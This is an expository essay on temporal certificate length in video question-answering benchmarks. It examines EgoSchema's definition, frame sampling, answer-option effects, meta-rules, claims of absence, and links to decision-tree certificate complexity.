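# Temporal certificate length: how much of a video a claim requires

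## Why a video's length does not show how much of it a question needs

In video question answering, a person or a computer model watches a video and answers a question about it. Researchers compare models on shared sets of these questions, called benchmarks, whose videos have grown from short clips to films and recordings of more than an hour. A video's running time is a poor measure of a question's difficulty, because the answer to a question about a two-hour film may appear in a few seconds of it. *EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshulakov and Malik, 2023) proposed a way to measure how much of a video is needed to verify an answer. A temporal certificate is the smallest set of clips that convinces a person that a stated answer is correct, without the rest of the video. The certificate length is the total duration of those clips.

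Take a recording of a school class that runs for more than an hour. One question about it is which feature of the teacher's map a student, Abby, pointed out in her first comment: hilly terrain, a graveyard, a train or a factory. Another is which of four students, Abby among them, was the most active during the first 45 minutes. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VideoOdyssey*, use both as sample questions for a benchmark of 100 videos that each last over an hour. (They do not state that the two questions belong to one recording, but the students' names match.)

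To confirm the answer about the map, a viewer needs the few seconds in which Abby speaks, and perhaps the minutes before them to be sure she had not spoken earlier. To confirm who the most active student is, the viewer has to watch four people for 45 minutes, because Dylan might talk a great deal in minute ten and then go quiet.

The difference affects how long a person needs to check such answers. If a model's answer is that Abby mentioned the graveyard, and it includes a time stamp, a person can jump to that moment and listen. If the answer is that Dylan was the most active student, no single time stamp helps, and the person has to either watch 45 minutes of class or trust the answer. In the annotation trials of *GAZE* (2025), a one-hour activity video took a person 60 minutes of work, and still took 43 minutes when models had marked up the footage beforehand.

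Checkers often have much less time than that. *VideoZeroBench* (2026) had humans verify each question in two rounds of three to five minutes each, and its "long" videos run for more than 15 minutes. A reviewer cannot watch a whole long video at normal speed in that time, so the check only works if the evidence takes up a small part of the video.

### Options, distractors and frames

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. The model receives the video, the question and a short list of options, one of which is correct. The wrong options are called distractors. *Static or Dynamic* (2025) reprints an example from Video-MME, a widely used benchmark, that asks what appears in a painting introduced in the video. The options are a little girl and a red balloon, a little boy and a red balloon, a little girl and a blue balloon, and an adult and a blue balloon. Good distractors make it hard to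 answer from partial information, and here a viewer who noticed only the balloon's colour would still have two options left. One clear look at the painting is enough to answer the question, however long the video is.

The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions where the model picks the correct option. Random guessing gives 25% with four options and 20% with five, so a reader has to compare any accuracy figure with the chance level.

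If a model answers in its own words, somebody has to grade the answers. Mangalam and colleagues chose multiple choice instead because the older automatic metrics for free text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, have well-known shortcomings. Researchers now often use a language model as the judge, but that has problems too. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) had two such judges grade the same answers and found average ratings up to 14.7 points apart on a 100-point scale. Multiple choice avoids the grading problem, but a model can sometimes work out the answer from the options. Researchers measure how much this helps with a blind baseline, which is the model's accuracy when it sees the question and options but no video.

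Models also take in a video differently from people. A video file is a sequence of still images, or frames (30 per second in EgoSchema's case), and the model typically receives only a selection of them. Jahagirdar, Kukleva and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Video*, describe the two common ways to make the selection:

- Uniform sampling takes a fixed number of frames, N, and spreads them over the whole video. If the video lasts T seconds, the frames lie about T/N seconds apart, so a longer video gets thinner coverage.
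- Fixed-rate sampling takes r frames per second, which gives about rT frames in total. The spacing stays the same and the cost grows with the video. In their own setup Jahagirdar and colleagues put a cap on the total, and once a video hits the cap the sampling becomes uniform again.

The videos in VideoOdyssey (He et al.) average 109 minutes. The visual part of the benchmark gives 128 frames per video to commercial models such as GPT-5.2, or one frame every 51 seconds for a video of average length. The audio-visual part usually gives 64 frames, or one every 102 seconds. Sampling a video of that length at one frame per second would take about 6,500 frames. In a three-minute clip, 128 frames would be one every 1.4 seconds.

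The number of frames sampled from a video affects scores a good deal. Jahagirdar and colleagues raised the number of uniformly sampled frames from 4 to 128 for one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its accuracy on Video-MME rose from 50.0% to 65.5%. On two other benchmarks, TempCompass and MVBench, the gains levelled off or reversed beyond 64 frames. So when a model fails a question about a long video, it may have misunderstood the events, or it may never have received a frame that showed them. The video's length directly affects the risk of missing those frames, but has no fixed connection with whether the model understands the events.

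### Short tasks in long videos

Mangalam and colleagues saw two problems with earlier long-video tasks. Some tasks had narrow targets, such as the ratio of likes a video received, because human behaviour is too varied to fit a list of labels. Others were really short-term tasks, each "only disguised as a long-term task". Mangalam and colleagues give MAD, a dataset of films, as an example of the second problem.

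*MAD* (Soldan, Pardo and colleagues, 2021) uses audio descriptions, the narration that professionals record so that blind and partially sighted people can follow a film. It matches more than 384,000 sentences of narration to the moments they describe. Given a sentence, such as one about a mother hanging up laundry outside a farmhouse, a model must find the matching moment in the film. This task, called language grounding, is similar to question answering, with a time span as the answer. The films average 110.77 minutes and the moments average 4.1 seconds, about 1/1,600 of the length of a film.

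In ActivityNet-Captions, an older dataset for the same task, videos average just under two minutes and moments average 37.1 seconds, nearly a third of the video. MAD's videos are more than fifty times as long, but confirming that a sentence fits its moment requires watching only about a ninth as much.

"Disguised" is a little unfair to MAD, though, because Soldan and colleagues were open about the short moments and presented them as part of the challenge. They had in mind the difficulty of searching for a moment, which comes from the length of the film. They call manual scrubbing through a film tedious and point out that a simple sliding-window method could produce hundreds of thousands of candidate moments in a long video. If a model gets 128 evenly spaced frames from an average MAD film, there is only about an 8% chance that one of them falls inside a given 4.1-second moment.

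Mangalam and colleagues deliberately left the search out of certificate length, because they wanted to measure how much video a viewer must understand once somebody has found the right part. *Neptune* (2024), a later benchmark paper, lists this omission as a drawback, since finding the right span takes annotators time and effort. Both positions seem reasonable, and they concern different quantities. MAD, for example, requires a long search to find a short span of video.

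He and colleagues attribute the many narrow questions about long videos to the effort of writing broader ones. They argue that tracking people and events across two hours of footage is exhausting, so annotators "instinctively compromise" and write simple questions about a small window. He and colleagues also say the load grows exponentially with duration, which seems to be emphasis rather than a measured result. But the basic incentive is plausible, because a question about one scene is far quicker to write and check than one about the whole film.

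Benchmarks labelled "long video" vary widely even in duration. Jahagirdar and colleagues give averages of 7.9 minutes for LongVideoBench, 41.1 minutes for the long portion of Video-MME and 67.3 minutes for LVBench. A reader who knows only that a model did well on "long video" can't tell the average running time to within a factor of eight, and knows even less about how much of the footage the questions required.

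### How Mangalam and colleagues built EgoSchema

Mangalam and colleagues tried to build a benchmark, EgoSchema, whose questions do require a lot of viewing. It has 5,063 questions, each with five options and a three-minute clip. The clips come from *Ego4D*, which contains more than 3,000 hours of first-person video. Narrators had already gone through that footage, pausing continually to write down what the camera wearer, "C", was doing. Mangalam and colleagues kept non-overlapping clips with at least 30 of these time-stamped sentences. Three minutes was a compromise, because one-minute clips would have been too short for the purpose and a sparser narration would have provided too little text for writing good questions.

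The language models GPT-4, Bard and Claude then wrote the questions from the narrations alone, without the video. They produced three questions per clip, each with one correct answer and four distractors. To get questions that draw on a large part of the clip, the instructions were to test whether students could summarise and compare long stretches of video, and to avoid questions that begin with "When" or "How many". One question is about the overarching behaviour of C and a man in a clip with playing cards and a notebook. To rule out the four distractors, a viewer has to recognise the objects, follow actions such as shuffling and taking notes, and work out from these what the two are doing overall. Mangalam and colleagues add that even a person cannot answer it from nine frames spread evenly over the clip.

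The questions then went through two filters. The first was a blind baseline, in which a language model tried to guess each answer from the text alone, and the team discarded every question it got right. This removed some sound questions, since a random guess is right one time in five, but the team had plenty to spare. For the second filter, annotators at a data-labelling company checked that the question made sense, that the marked answer was correct and the distractors wrong, and that the certificate was at least 30 seconds long. Only a fifth to a quarter of the questions passed the first round of these checks, and more than 97% of those passed a second round.

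The human filter has probably lost less of its effectiveness than the blind one. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, cites a score of 31.3% on EgoSchema for a language model given no video. Piercy and colleagues tested a much newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, on the 500 questions with public answers. It scored 80.6% with the video and 47.6% without. Chance is 20%, so the model kept 45% of its margin over guessing when it had no video. Piercy and colleagues do not conclude that it had memorised the test, because general knowledge and clues in the wording could produce the same result.

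Option length is likely one clue to the correct answer. In their printed prompts, Mangalam and colleagues told the language models to make the wrong answers "significantly longer than correct answers". In one sample output, the correct option, that C and the man "have a casual, friendly relationship", is the shortest of the five. Piercy and colleagues also tried a simple rule that uses only the question and options, with no model. It scored 29.7% on EgoSchema, a wider margin over chance than on any of the other five benchmarks they tested. Option length may well contribute to that, though the score alone doesn't prove it. A model can therefore get a question right without seeing the footage a person would need. This doesn't shorten the certificates, which describe what a person needs to see to be convinced.

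Mangalam and colleagues introduced the EgoSchema benchmark along with a scale on which a task is short if its certificates last about 1 second, long-form at about 10 seconds and very long-form at about 100 seconds. They estimate that EgoSchema's median certificate is close to 100 seconds, so its three-minute clips of people playing cards and tidying kitchens count as very long-form and rank above the feature films in MAD.

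The classes have no set boundaries, so it is unclear where MAD belongs. Its certificate length of 4.1 seconds is closer to 1 second than to 10 on a linear scale, but closer to 10 on a logarithmic one. The classes also don't extend far enough for some questions. To confirm which student was the most active in a 45-minute class, a person might have to watch around 2,700 seconds of video, more than ten times the length for "very long-form".

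## What a temporal certificate is

Mangalam and colleagues define a temporal certificate as the minimum set of clips "both necessary and sufficient to convince a human verifier" that the marked annotation is correct. The marked annotation is whatever the dataset records as the right answer: the correct option in a multiple-choice benchmark, the label in an action-recognition dataset, or a start and end time in a dataset about when actions happen.

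The term "certificate" comes from computational complexity, where it means evidence that makes an answer quick to check, however hard the evidence was to find. Suppose somebody claims that 8,633 is not prime. Finding a factor by hand could take a while, but anybody who is given 89 and 97 can multiply them and confirm the claim. The clips in a temporal certificate play the same role for a claim about a video as those two factors do here.

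### The definition in symbols

Take a video that lasts $T$ seconds and a correct answer $a$ to a question about it. Let $S$ be a set of non-overlapping clips from the video, where clip $i$ runs from second $s_i$ to second $e_i$. The total duration of the set is

$$d(S) = \sum_i (e_i - s_i)$$

Some of these sets would convince the verifier that $a$ is correct even if she saw nothing else. Call the collection of all such sets $\mathcal{C}$. The certificate length is then

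$$L = \min_{S \in \mathcal{C}} d(S)$$

and a temporal certificate is any set in $\mathcal{C}$ with duration $L$. Dividing by the running time gives the certificate share, $L/T$.

Mangalam and colleagues give the definition only in words, and writing it as a formula requires a few decisions. One is whether the "minimum" set is the one with the fewest clips or the one with the shortest total duration. If one unbroken 30-second clip is convincing, and so are three 5-second clips from elsewhere in the video, then under the formula the minimum set is the three short clips. *MiniVer-V* (2026) counts pieces of evidence instead. Its annotators marked minimal sufficient evidence for 195 claims about short videos, and the median set has three pieces, from an average pool of 28.3. This count is useful, but it doesn't show how many seconds a person would have to watch, which certificate length is meant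 to measure.

Another decision is whether the clips keep their places in time. A mathematical set has no order, but a verifier confirming that a man poured the coffee before he sat down needs to know which clip came first. Order matters within a clip as well. In *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026), researchers cut first-person videos down to small regions that people could only just recognise, then scrambled them in time. In about 73% of the cases tested (345 of them), recognition fell below the 50% threshold. These clips were already barely recognisable, so people would presumably recognise ordinary footage more often after scrambling. Still, it seems right to assume that the verifier sees each clip in its normal order and knows when it occurs.

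If even the whole video would not convince the verifier, perhaps because the event happened off camera, then $\mathcal{C}$ is empty and the answer has no certificate. If she is convinced before seeing any video, $L$ is zero.

Nobody could find $L$ by trying every set of frames, because a three-minute EgoSchema video has 5,400 frames and so $2^{5400}$ possible selections. Instead, an annotator picks clips that seem to be enough and trims them, and may well miss a shorter set elsewhere in the video.

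### Very short clips and clips close together

Mangalam and colleagues set a minimum certificate length of 0.1 seconds, or three frames of EgoSchema's video, because people find it hard to mark the exact start and end of anything shorter. This minimum probably distorts little, since people need about that long to recognise an action. In *Actions at a glance*, participants picked up some information about an action from a stimulus shown for 60 milliseconds, but needed roughly 100 milliseconds to recognise a specific one, such as doing pottery. A more specific claim can therefore need more viewing.

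Two clips less than 5 seconds apart count as one. Mangalam and colleagues do not state whether the gap adds to the certificate length. It probably does, because the length is a sum of durations, and merging two clips without counting the gap would leave the sum unchanged.

Their instructions to annotators mention a certificate made of clips of 5, 20 and 15 seconds. Suppose these clips lie in a three-minute video as follows:

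- 0:10 to 0:15
- 1:00 to 1:20
- 2:00 to 2:15

The gaps are 45 and 40 seconds long, so nothing merges. The certificate length is 5 + 20 + 15 = 40 seconds and the certificate share is 40/180, or 22%. The stretch from the start of the first clip to the end of the last is 125 seconds, but that figure plays no part in the measure. (He and colleagues also read EgoSchema's certificate length as the total of the subclips.)

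If the 5-second clip instead ran from 0:52 to 0:57, it would end 3 seconds before the next clip starts, so the two would merge into one 28-second clip from 0:52 to 1:20. With the 15-second clip, the total would be 43 seconds if the gap counts and still 40 if it does not.

Three seconds hardly matter here, but the merging rule can matter a lot when the evidence is a string of glimpses. Suppose a verifier needs ten glimpses of 0.1 seconds each. If they are 4 seconds apart, they merge into one clip of 37 seconds, of which 36 are gaps. If they are 6 seconds apart, nothing merges and the certificate length is 1 second. A question with the first spacing would pass EgoSchema's 30-second minimum and one with the second would fall far short, although both require the same ten glimpses. Merging has a practical justification, since a person who had to jump forward every four seconds would rather let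 the video play. But a reader who compares two published certificate lengths can't tell how much of each is gap.

The last convention concerns facts that the verifier has to check at several places in the video. Here Mangalam and colleagues let the annotator make "a reasonable judgment" about how much to include. Take the claim that a cook wore gloves the whole time. One annotator might accept a glimpse of the cook's hands during each of six well-separated steps, which comes to 0.6 seconds. Another might want to see all three minutes. I.e., two defensible judgments about the same claim can differ by a factor of 300. (Counts and claims of absence raise this problem more sharply.)

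### Meta-rules

The verifier may also rely on conventions that hold for the whole dataset, which Mangalam and colleagues call meta-rules. Their main example is Kinetics-400, a dataset of short clips that each carry one of 400 action labels. Suppose a 10-second clip is labeled "skiing". A verifier who does not know that the labels are mutually exclusive has to watch all 10 seconds, because one of the other 399 actions might also occur. If she knows that every clip belongs to exactly one class, she needs to see only a few frames of skiing, and the certificate shrinks to a fraction of a second.

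Datasets about when actions happen also have a meta-rule that the action fills one unbroken stretch of video. Without it, a verifier who had confirmed a high jump from 0:20 to 0:26 would still have to watch the rest of the video in case there was a second jump.

Mangalam and colleagues argue that certificates would be "spuriously long" if the verifier did not know such meta-rules, which seems right for comparing datasets. But the verifier takes these rules on trust. If somebody in a Kinetics clip skis for eight seconds and then stops to drink, a few frames of skiing still confirm the label, mostly because the verifier assumes the rule holds.

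Someone checking a claim about ordinary footage usually has no such rule. To confirm that a man on a security recording did nothing but sort parcels for ten minutes, they have to watch all ten minutes. So a certificate length from a labelled dataset may be a poor guide to similar-sounding claims about other videos.

### What "necessary" can mean

The phrase "necessary and sufficient" is still in use. *Keep It Simple* (2026), for example, repeats it in an analysis of Video-MME. Taken literally, the phrase leaves some easily checked claims without a certificate. Suppose the final score of a football match appears on screen at 1:34:00 and again at 1:38:00. Either clip is sufficient to confirm the score, but neither is necessary, because a verifier could use the other. The pair isn't necessary either. No set of clips is both necessary and sufficient, so the claim has no certificate.

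The definition works if "necessary" applies only within the chosen set, meaning that the verifier needs every part of that set. The clips at 1:34:00 and 1:38:00 each meet this condition alone, but the two together do not, because the verifier needs only one of them. If the clips are equally long, the video has two certificates for the same claim but a single certificate length.

*Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (Wijayasingha, 2026) applies a version of this condition to computer models. A set of frames is sufficient if the model's confidence in its original prediction barely falls when it receives only those frames, and minimal if no smaller part of the set is sufficient. To find such a set, the algorithm starts with the full video and repeatedly removes the frame whose removal lowers the model's confidence least. It replaces each removed frame with a copy of the nearest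 earlier frame that remains, so the video keeps its length. After removing every frame, it puts frames back in reverse order, the most important first, until the model's confidence has recovered. It then sets those frames aside and searches the rest of the video for another set.

Wijayasingha found that one video can hold several such sets with no frames in common. The experiments used short action clips, and the search finds only approximately minimal sets. But long videos probably repeat more than short clips, so there is no obvious reason why redundancy would be rarer in them.

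A set of video segments can be much longer than another set that supports the same claim, even if no part of it can be removed. Suppose a two-minute conversation gradually reveals a character's job, and a caption elsewhere states it for three seconds. If a verifier who sees only the conversation needs all of it to be sure, no part of the conversation can be removed, but the caption alone would also be enough. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, 2020) draws this distinction for still images. It calls a patch of an image locally minimal if a neural network can classify the image from that patch but not from the smaller patches inside it. An image can have many locally minimal patches of different sizes, and the globally minimal patch is no larger than any of them.

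Certificate length corresponds to the global version. The shortest convincing set can't contain anything superfluous, because removing it would leave a shorter convincing set. So once "minimum" refers to total duration, the definition doesn't need the word "necessary". But an annotator can easily stop at a local minimum. She might find the conversation, check that she needs all of it, and never find the caption.

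Some benchmark builders do test for necessity. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built VES-Bench, a set of 600 four-option questions that ask for the order of events or how often an event occurs. Each question comes with a list of intervals, on average 3.4 intervals of 16.2 seconds. For every question, a person and a vision-language model tried to answer with one interval missing, for each interval in turn. The question stayed in only if both judged that none of these incomplete sets settled the answer. (This was one of several checks, which together cut 1,024 candidates to 600.)

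The test detects unneeded intervals, but it can't show that the set is the shortest. The person and the model saw only the listed intervals, so a second showing of the same event elsewhere in the video would not affect the result. A few unneeded seconds at the start of each interval would not affect it either, because the test removes whole intervals and doesn't trim them. The summed length of the intervals is probably best read as an upper limit on the certificate length, at least for the ordering questions.

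*Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about brief events, uses a stricter test, in which two annotators check whether a viewer who missed the key moment could still infer the answer from everything around it. One question that passed asks for the sequence of colours in a video of a missile, which changes from green through yellow and orange to red. A viewer who saw only the green and red stages could not supply the middle two. The literal wording works for questions like this one because the key moment is necessary as well as sufficient. But the benchmark ensures this by revising or removing questions whose answer a viewer could infer without the moment, and a model's answers about ordinary footage aren't filtered this way.

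### The verifier, the standard and the answer options

The collection $\mathcal{C}$ contains the sets of clips that convince "the verifier", and so far that has hidden several choices. One way to make them visible is to write the verifier's confidence in the answer as a probability:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{\, S : p(a \mid S, K, O) \ge \theta \,\}$$

Here $K$ is what the verifier already knows (including any meta-rules), $O$ is the list of answer options, if there is one, and $\theta$ is how sure she has to be. Mangalam and colleagues specify the meta-rules carefully but give no numerical threshold for "convince". Changing $K$, $O$ or $\theta$ can change the certificate length even if the video and the answer stay the same.

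Background knowledge is probably the most familiar of these. To confirm that Abby pointed out the graveyard on the teacher's map, a verifier has to know which student is Abby. A teacher at the school would need only the few seconds in which Abby speaks, but a stranger would also need a clip in which somebody calls her by name. A strong chess player can confirm a checkmate from one frame, while a beginner may have to wait until the players shake hands. *Neptune* lists subjectivity among the drawbacks of temporal certificates, and examples like these seem to support this.

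People also differ when no special knowledge is involved. In *What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?*, Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman (2021) looked for the least video people need to recognise an action such as mopping or rowing. They began with a small square region from two to five frames of a clip, played in a loop. They then made it smaller or blurrier, or removed a frame, and showed each version to 30 people, who described the object and the action in their own words. A version counted as recognisable if more than half of them got both right. The search ended when a version was recognisable but none of its reduced versions were.

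The 20 minimal videos they analysed had two frames each, and on average 71% of viewers recognised them. With only one of the two frames, recognition fell to 16%. That is a steep drop, and good evidence that human recognition can depend on every piece of a small set. But it also means that about one viewer in six could manage with a single frame, while more than a quarter could not manage with two. Those people have different certificates for the same claim. (The frames were only about 20 pixels wide, so differences between viewers are likely smaller for normal video.)

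The 50% criterion is also a choice. If Ben-Yosef and colleagues had required 90%, the average minimal video would have failed, and so would the next larger version, which 81% of viewers recognised. The original clips, which averaged 175 frames, reached 94%.

A higher standard can never shorten a certificate. Any set of clips that makes the verifier 99% sure also makes her at least 90% sure, so raising $\theta$ can only remove sets from $\mathcal{C}$, and the minimum over the remaining sets is the same or larger. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum found a corresponding effect in images, where the minimal patches grew as they required higher accuracy. Wijayasingha makes the standard explicit as a permitted relative drop in confidence, $\tau$. If the model's confidence in its prediction is 90% on the full video and $\tau$ is 10%, a sufficient set must keep it at 81% or above. It would be hard to ask human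 annotators for such precision, but even a rough instruction, such as "be as sure as you would be after watching everything", would make certificate lengths from different teams easier to compare.

The answer options can matter just as much. Suppose the correct answer is that event A happened first, then B, then C. To confirm this sentence by itself, a verifier needs to see all three events. Now suppose it is one of four options:

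- A, B, C
- B, A, C
- B, C, A
- C, B, A

Only the first option has A before B. A verifier who sees A and B, and knows when each clip occurs, can choose correctly without seeing C. With clips of 16.2 seconds, the average in VES-Bench, the certificate falls from 48.6 seconds to 32.4. The test that Liu and colleagues use would reject this question because the clip of C is unnecessary, but the question would pass with better distractors.

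The effect also appears in image classification. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum first used a standard dataset of ten classes, several of which came in similar pairs, such as cars and trucks. With small patches, their network often assigned images from both classes of a pair to just one of them, apparently because features such as wheels look much the same on both. They then put together a set of classes with fewer such similarities. It included cars but not trucks, so a wheel was good evidence for "car".

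An example printed with the prompts in Mangalam and colleagues' paper shows what this means for EgoSchema. In the correct option, the primary activity in an apartment is a man playing the guitar, which sets a relaxed mood. According to the narration, he plays with interruptions from about 14 seconds into the clip until he puts the guitar down at 120 seconds. A verifier who couldn't see the options would have to watch a large part of the three minutes to confirm that this is the *primary* activity. If she could see them, ten seconds of relaxed guitar playing would be enough to make three of the distractors hard to believe, since they describe a heated argument, anxious pacing and a planned crime.

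The fourth distractor is harder to rule out because it is partly true. According to it, the main activity is C (the camera wearer) staring at different objects, and the narration does mention C staring at a lamp, a window and a table. EgoSchema's annotators could keep such an option because their instructions required only that each wrong answer be "less correct" than the marked one. The meta-rule for EgoSchema is therefore that one option is the best, which is weaker than a rule that only one is true. A verifier who has confirmed that the man plays the guitar still has to compare that with the staring.

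Answer options can lengthen a certificate as well as shorten it. If exactly one option can be true, a verifier who has confirmed it can stop watching without checking the others, so the options can only save time. If several options can be partly true, she has to confirm the answer and then watch enough to be sure that no other option describes the video better.

### What the verifier starts with

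Certificate length leaves out the search, so the verifier starts with clips that somebody has already found. If the same three clips from the earlier example lay in a three-hour recording, $L$ would still be 40 seconds. The certificate share would fall from 22% to about 0.4%, and finding the clips would presumably take much more work.

Annotators don't always find the whole certificate themselves. *ReXTime* (2024), a benchmark about events that happen at different times, follows Mangalam and colleagues' method. Its annotators receive the question, the answer and the answer's time span, so they only have to find the span of the event in the question.

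The verifier also starts with the answer, which makes her task a little easier than answering the question. People often blur the two tasks. *Keep It Simple* takes the certificate length as the amount of video one has to comprehend to answer a typical question, and He and colleagues define their continuous variant in terms of answering. The difference is probably small with multiple-choice questions, because clips that confirm one option usually also let a person pick it. The difference is larger for open questions. A viewer who sees a clip of an unfamiliar tool might not know what it is, but could easily agree that it is a cheese wire once somebody suggests it.

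Unlike a pair of factors, a set of clips can convince a verifier of a false claim. No two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to a prime, so nobody can fake a certificate that a prime number is composite. But two minutes of clips in which Dylan answers every question might convince a trusting verifier that he was the most active student, even if Abby spoke far more over the 45 minutes. Mangalam and colleagues avoid this problem by defining certificates only for correct answers, which works for measuring a benchmark whose answers are known. A person checking a model's answer doesn't know whether it is correct, and the same model may have selected the clips. If she allows for that, she will want to see more of the video before she is convinced, which makes the certificate longer.

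## Claims of absence, counts and false claims

How much of a video a verifier needs to see depends largely on the kind of claim she is checking. Suppose a fixed camera films the only door of a shop for 60 minutes, and a particular man would take 5 seconds to walk in. The verifier can confirm that he enters from one 5-second clip, but she has to watch the whole hour to confirm that he never does.

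The amounts of video required swap when the claims are false. If someone claims that the man never enters but he does, the same 5-second clip is a refuting clip, meaning that it is enough to show the claim is false. A false claim that he enters has no short refuting clip, because he could have entered during any stretch the verifier hasn't watched.

Here is what it takes to confirm or refute five claims about this recording:

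| Claim | What confirms it if true | What refutes it if false |
|---|---|---|
| The man enters | One entrance (5 seconds) | The whole hour |
| The man never enters | The whole hour | One entrance (5 seconds) |
| He enters three times | The whole hour | Four entrances (20 seconds) if he enters more often, nearly the whole hour if he enters less often |
| He first enters at 40:00 | Everything up to and including that entrance (40 minutes and 5 seconds) | An earlier entrance, or the door at 40:00 with nobody coming in (5 seconds) |
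| The mood is relaxed | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |

"Three times" means exactly three times here. For "at least three times", the three entrances would be enough, which is 15 seconds of video. People often leave open which of these they mean, though the difference in viewing time is almost an hour. (The table has "nearly the whole hour" because, if the man enters only twice, the verifier can skip those two entrances. Two unseen stretches of 5 seconds have no room for a third.)

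The claim that the man first comes in at 40:00 takes more video to verify than to refute. If it is true, the verifier has to check all of the first 40 minutes to rule out an earlier entrance. If it is false, a 5-second clip is always enough to refute it, because the man either came in earlier or didn't come in at 40:00. The last 20 minutes don't matter in either case.

The claim about the mood requires no fixed amount of video because it summarises the hour and allows exceptions. EgoSchema has answers of this kind. Mangalam and colleagues print one question whose correct option describes the interactions in an apartment as "casual and relaxed", while a distractor describes "a profound sense of conflict and tension". One cross word would not refute the correct option. But a ten-second punch could outweigh 59 minutes of friendly chat, so the amount of video required depends more on the verifier's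 judgment than on the claim's wording. People don't use "relaxed" to mean relaxed for more than half of the time. If they did, a verifier could confirm the claim with just over 30 minutes of relaxed footage and refute it with 30 minutes of tense footage.

### Certificates for yes and no

Mangalam and colleagues cite a 2009 textbook on complexity theory by Sanjeev Arora and Boaz Barak for the idea of a certificate. A draft chapter of that book, *Decision Trees* (Arora and Barak, 2006), covers certificate complexity, which measures how much of an input someone must see to be sure of an answer. Certificate complexity is closer to the case of video than the earlier example of factors, where a certificate reduces calculation rather than viewing.

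Let the input $x$ be a string of $n$ bits, each 0 or 1, and let $f$ be a function that gives every such string the answer yes (1) or no (0). A certificate for $x$ is a set of positions whose bits settle the answer, whatever the other bits are. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) uses $C(f,x)$ for the size of the smallest certificate and defines the worst case separately for each answer:

$$C_1(f) = \max_{x:\,f(x)=1} C(f,x) \qquad\quad C_0(f) = \max_{x:\,f(x)=0} C(f,x)$$

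$C_1$ is therefore the number of bits enough to certify any yes answer, and $C_0$ is the number enough to certify any no answer.

To find the answer for an unknown input, someone can read one bit at a time and choose each bit based on the earlier ones. The decision-tree complexity, $D(f)$, is the number of bits that the best such strategy reads on its worst input.

To apply this to the shop, divide the hour into 720 slots of 5 seconds. A slot's bit is 1 if the man enters during it. "Does he enter?" is then the OR function, whose answer is yes if at least one bit is 1:

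- A yes needs one slot, so $C_1 = 1$.
- A no needs every slot, so $C_0 = 720$.
- Finding the answer can take every slot too, so $D = 720$.

Arora and Barak explain the last figure with an adversary who sets each bit only when the viewer looks at it. Whatever order the viewer chooses, the adversary makes the first 719 slots checked empty, so the answer still depends on the last one. An unlucky viewer may therefore have to watch the whole hour even if the man does enter, although a 5-second clip would have been enough to confirm that he does.

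In *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026) separate the two tasks more formally. In their certification task, a checker knows one input and its answer in advance, then receives an input she can't see in full. She must accept if it is the known input and reject if its answer is different. They point out that certification is never harder than finding the answer, since the checker could always find the answer and compare it with the known one.

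### How the two certificates limit the search

The two certificate sizes also limit the cost of finding the answer:

$$D(f) \le C_0(f) \cdot C_1(f)$$

Arora and Barak state the bound as $C(f)^2$, where $C$ is the larger of $C_0$ and $C_1$, but their proof gives the product $C_0 C_1$. For the OR function, this product is 720 × 1 = 720, which equals the number of inputs that must be read in the worst case.

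Kayal and colleagues give the example of a function whose input is divided into blocks and whose answer is yes if every block contains at least one 1. Suppose a warning light on a machine should flash at least once a minute, and we want to know whether it did so throughout an hour. Each second is a bit, with a 1 for a flash, and each minute is a block. A verifier can confirm a yes from one flash per minute, or 60 seconds of video. She can confirm a no from a single minute without a flash, which is also 60 seconds. But a viewer who doesn't know the answer may have to watch all 3,600 seconds, because the flash in each minute might come in the last second she checks. The bound is also 60 × 60, or 3,600.

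The proof relies on the fact that every certificate for yes must disagree with every certificate for no about at least one bit. Otherwise a single input could contain both and have two answers. A viewer can use this as follows:

1. She picks a possible certificate for no that fits what she has seen so far, and looks at all its positions. This takes at most $C_0$ looks.
2. If the bits match the certificate, the answer is no and she stops.
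3. If they don't, she has still checked at least one more position of every certificate for yes that remains possible. She goes back to step 1.

A certificate for yes has at most $C_1$ positions, so the answer is settled after at most $C_1$ rounds. In the light example, she watches one full minute per round. If there is no flash, the answer is no; otherwise, she has one fewer minute left to check.

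If both answers always have short certificates, the search is short as well. For example, if every yes took at most three slots and every no at most four, a viewer with a good strategy would need at most 12 slots, even in a video of 720. This would be useful for estimating the length of a search from certificate length, but it doesn't carry over well to video.

### Where the comparison with viewers fails

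The main problem is meta-rules, because they exclude some combinations of bits and the bound only holds in general if every combination can occur. Suppose the verifier knows that the man enters exactly once, and the question is whether he does so in the first half-hour. A 5-second clip of him at minute 10 confirms a yes, and one at minute 50 confirms a no. Both certificates take one slot, so the bound would put the search at one slot, but a viewer may have to watch one full half-hour, or 360 slots, before she knows.

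The proof fails because the two clips have no slot in common. Only the rule prevents both from being real. Many questions about long videos have this form because they ask about an event that the viewer can assume happens only once. MAD's task is similar, with short certificates and a very long search.

Video also differs from a string of unrelated bits because things stay in view for some time, so a viewer may not need to watch all of it to confirm an absence. How much they need to watch depends on how briefly the thing could have been there. If the man takes 5 seconds to walk in, a viewer who glimpses the door every 4 seconds can't miss him. That is 900 glimpses in an hour, or 90 seconds of video at 0.1 seconds each. (EgoSchema's rule for clips less than 5 seconds apart would merge them back into roughly the whole hour.) If the camera showed the whole inside of the shop and customers always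 stayed for at least ten minutes, six glimpses would be enough, at minutes 10, 20 and so on up to 60.

$C_0$ and $C_1$ describe the worst case, while benchmark builders usually report a median or an average. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* also defines an average over all possible inputs. For the OR function with 720 slots, the empty input needs a certificate of all 720 slots, which is the worst case, and every other input needs only one. The average is therefore $1 + 719/2^{720}$, which is almost exactly 1. Real videos don't contain entrances at random, but a benchmark's average can likewise be low even when some certificates are long, if most of its questions are about things that do happen.

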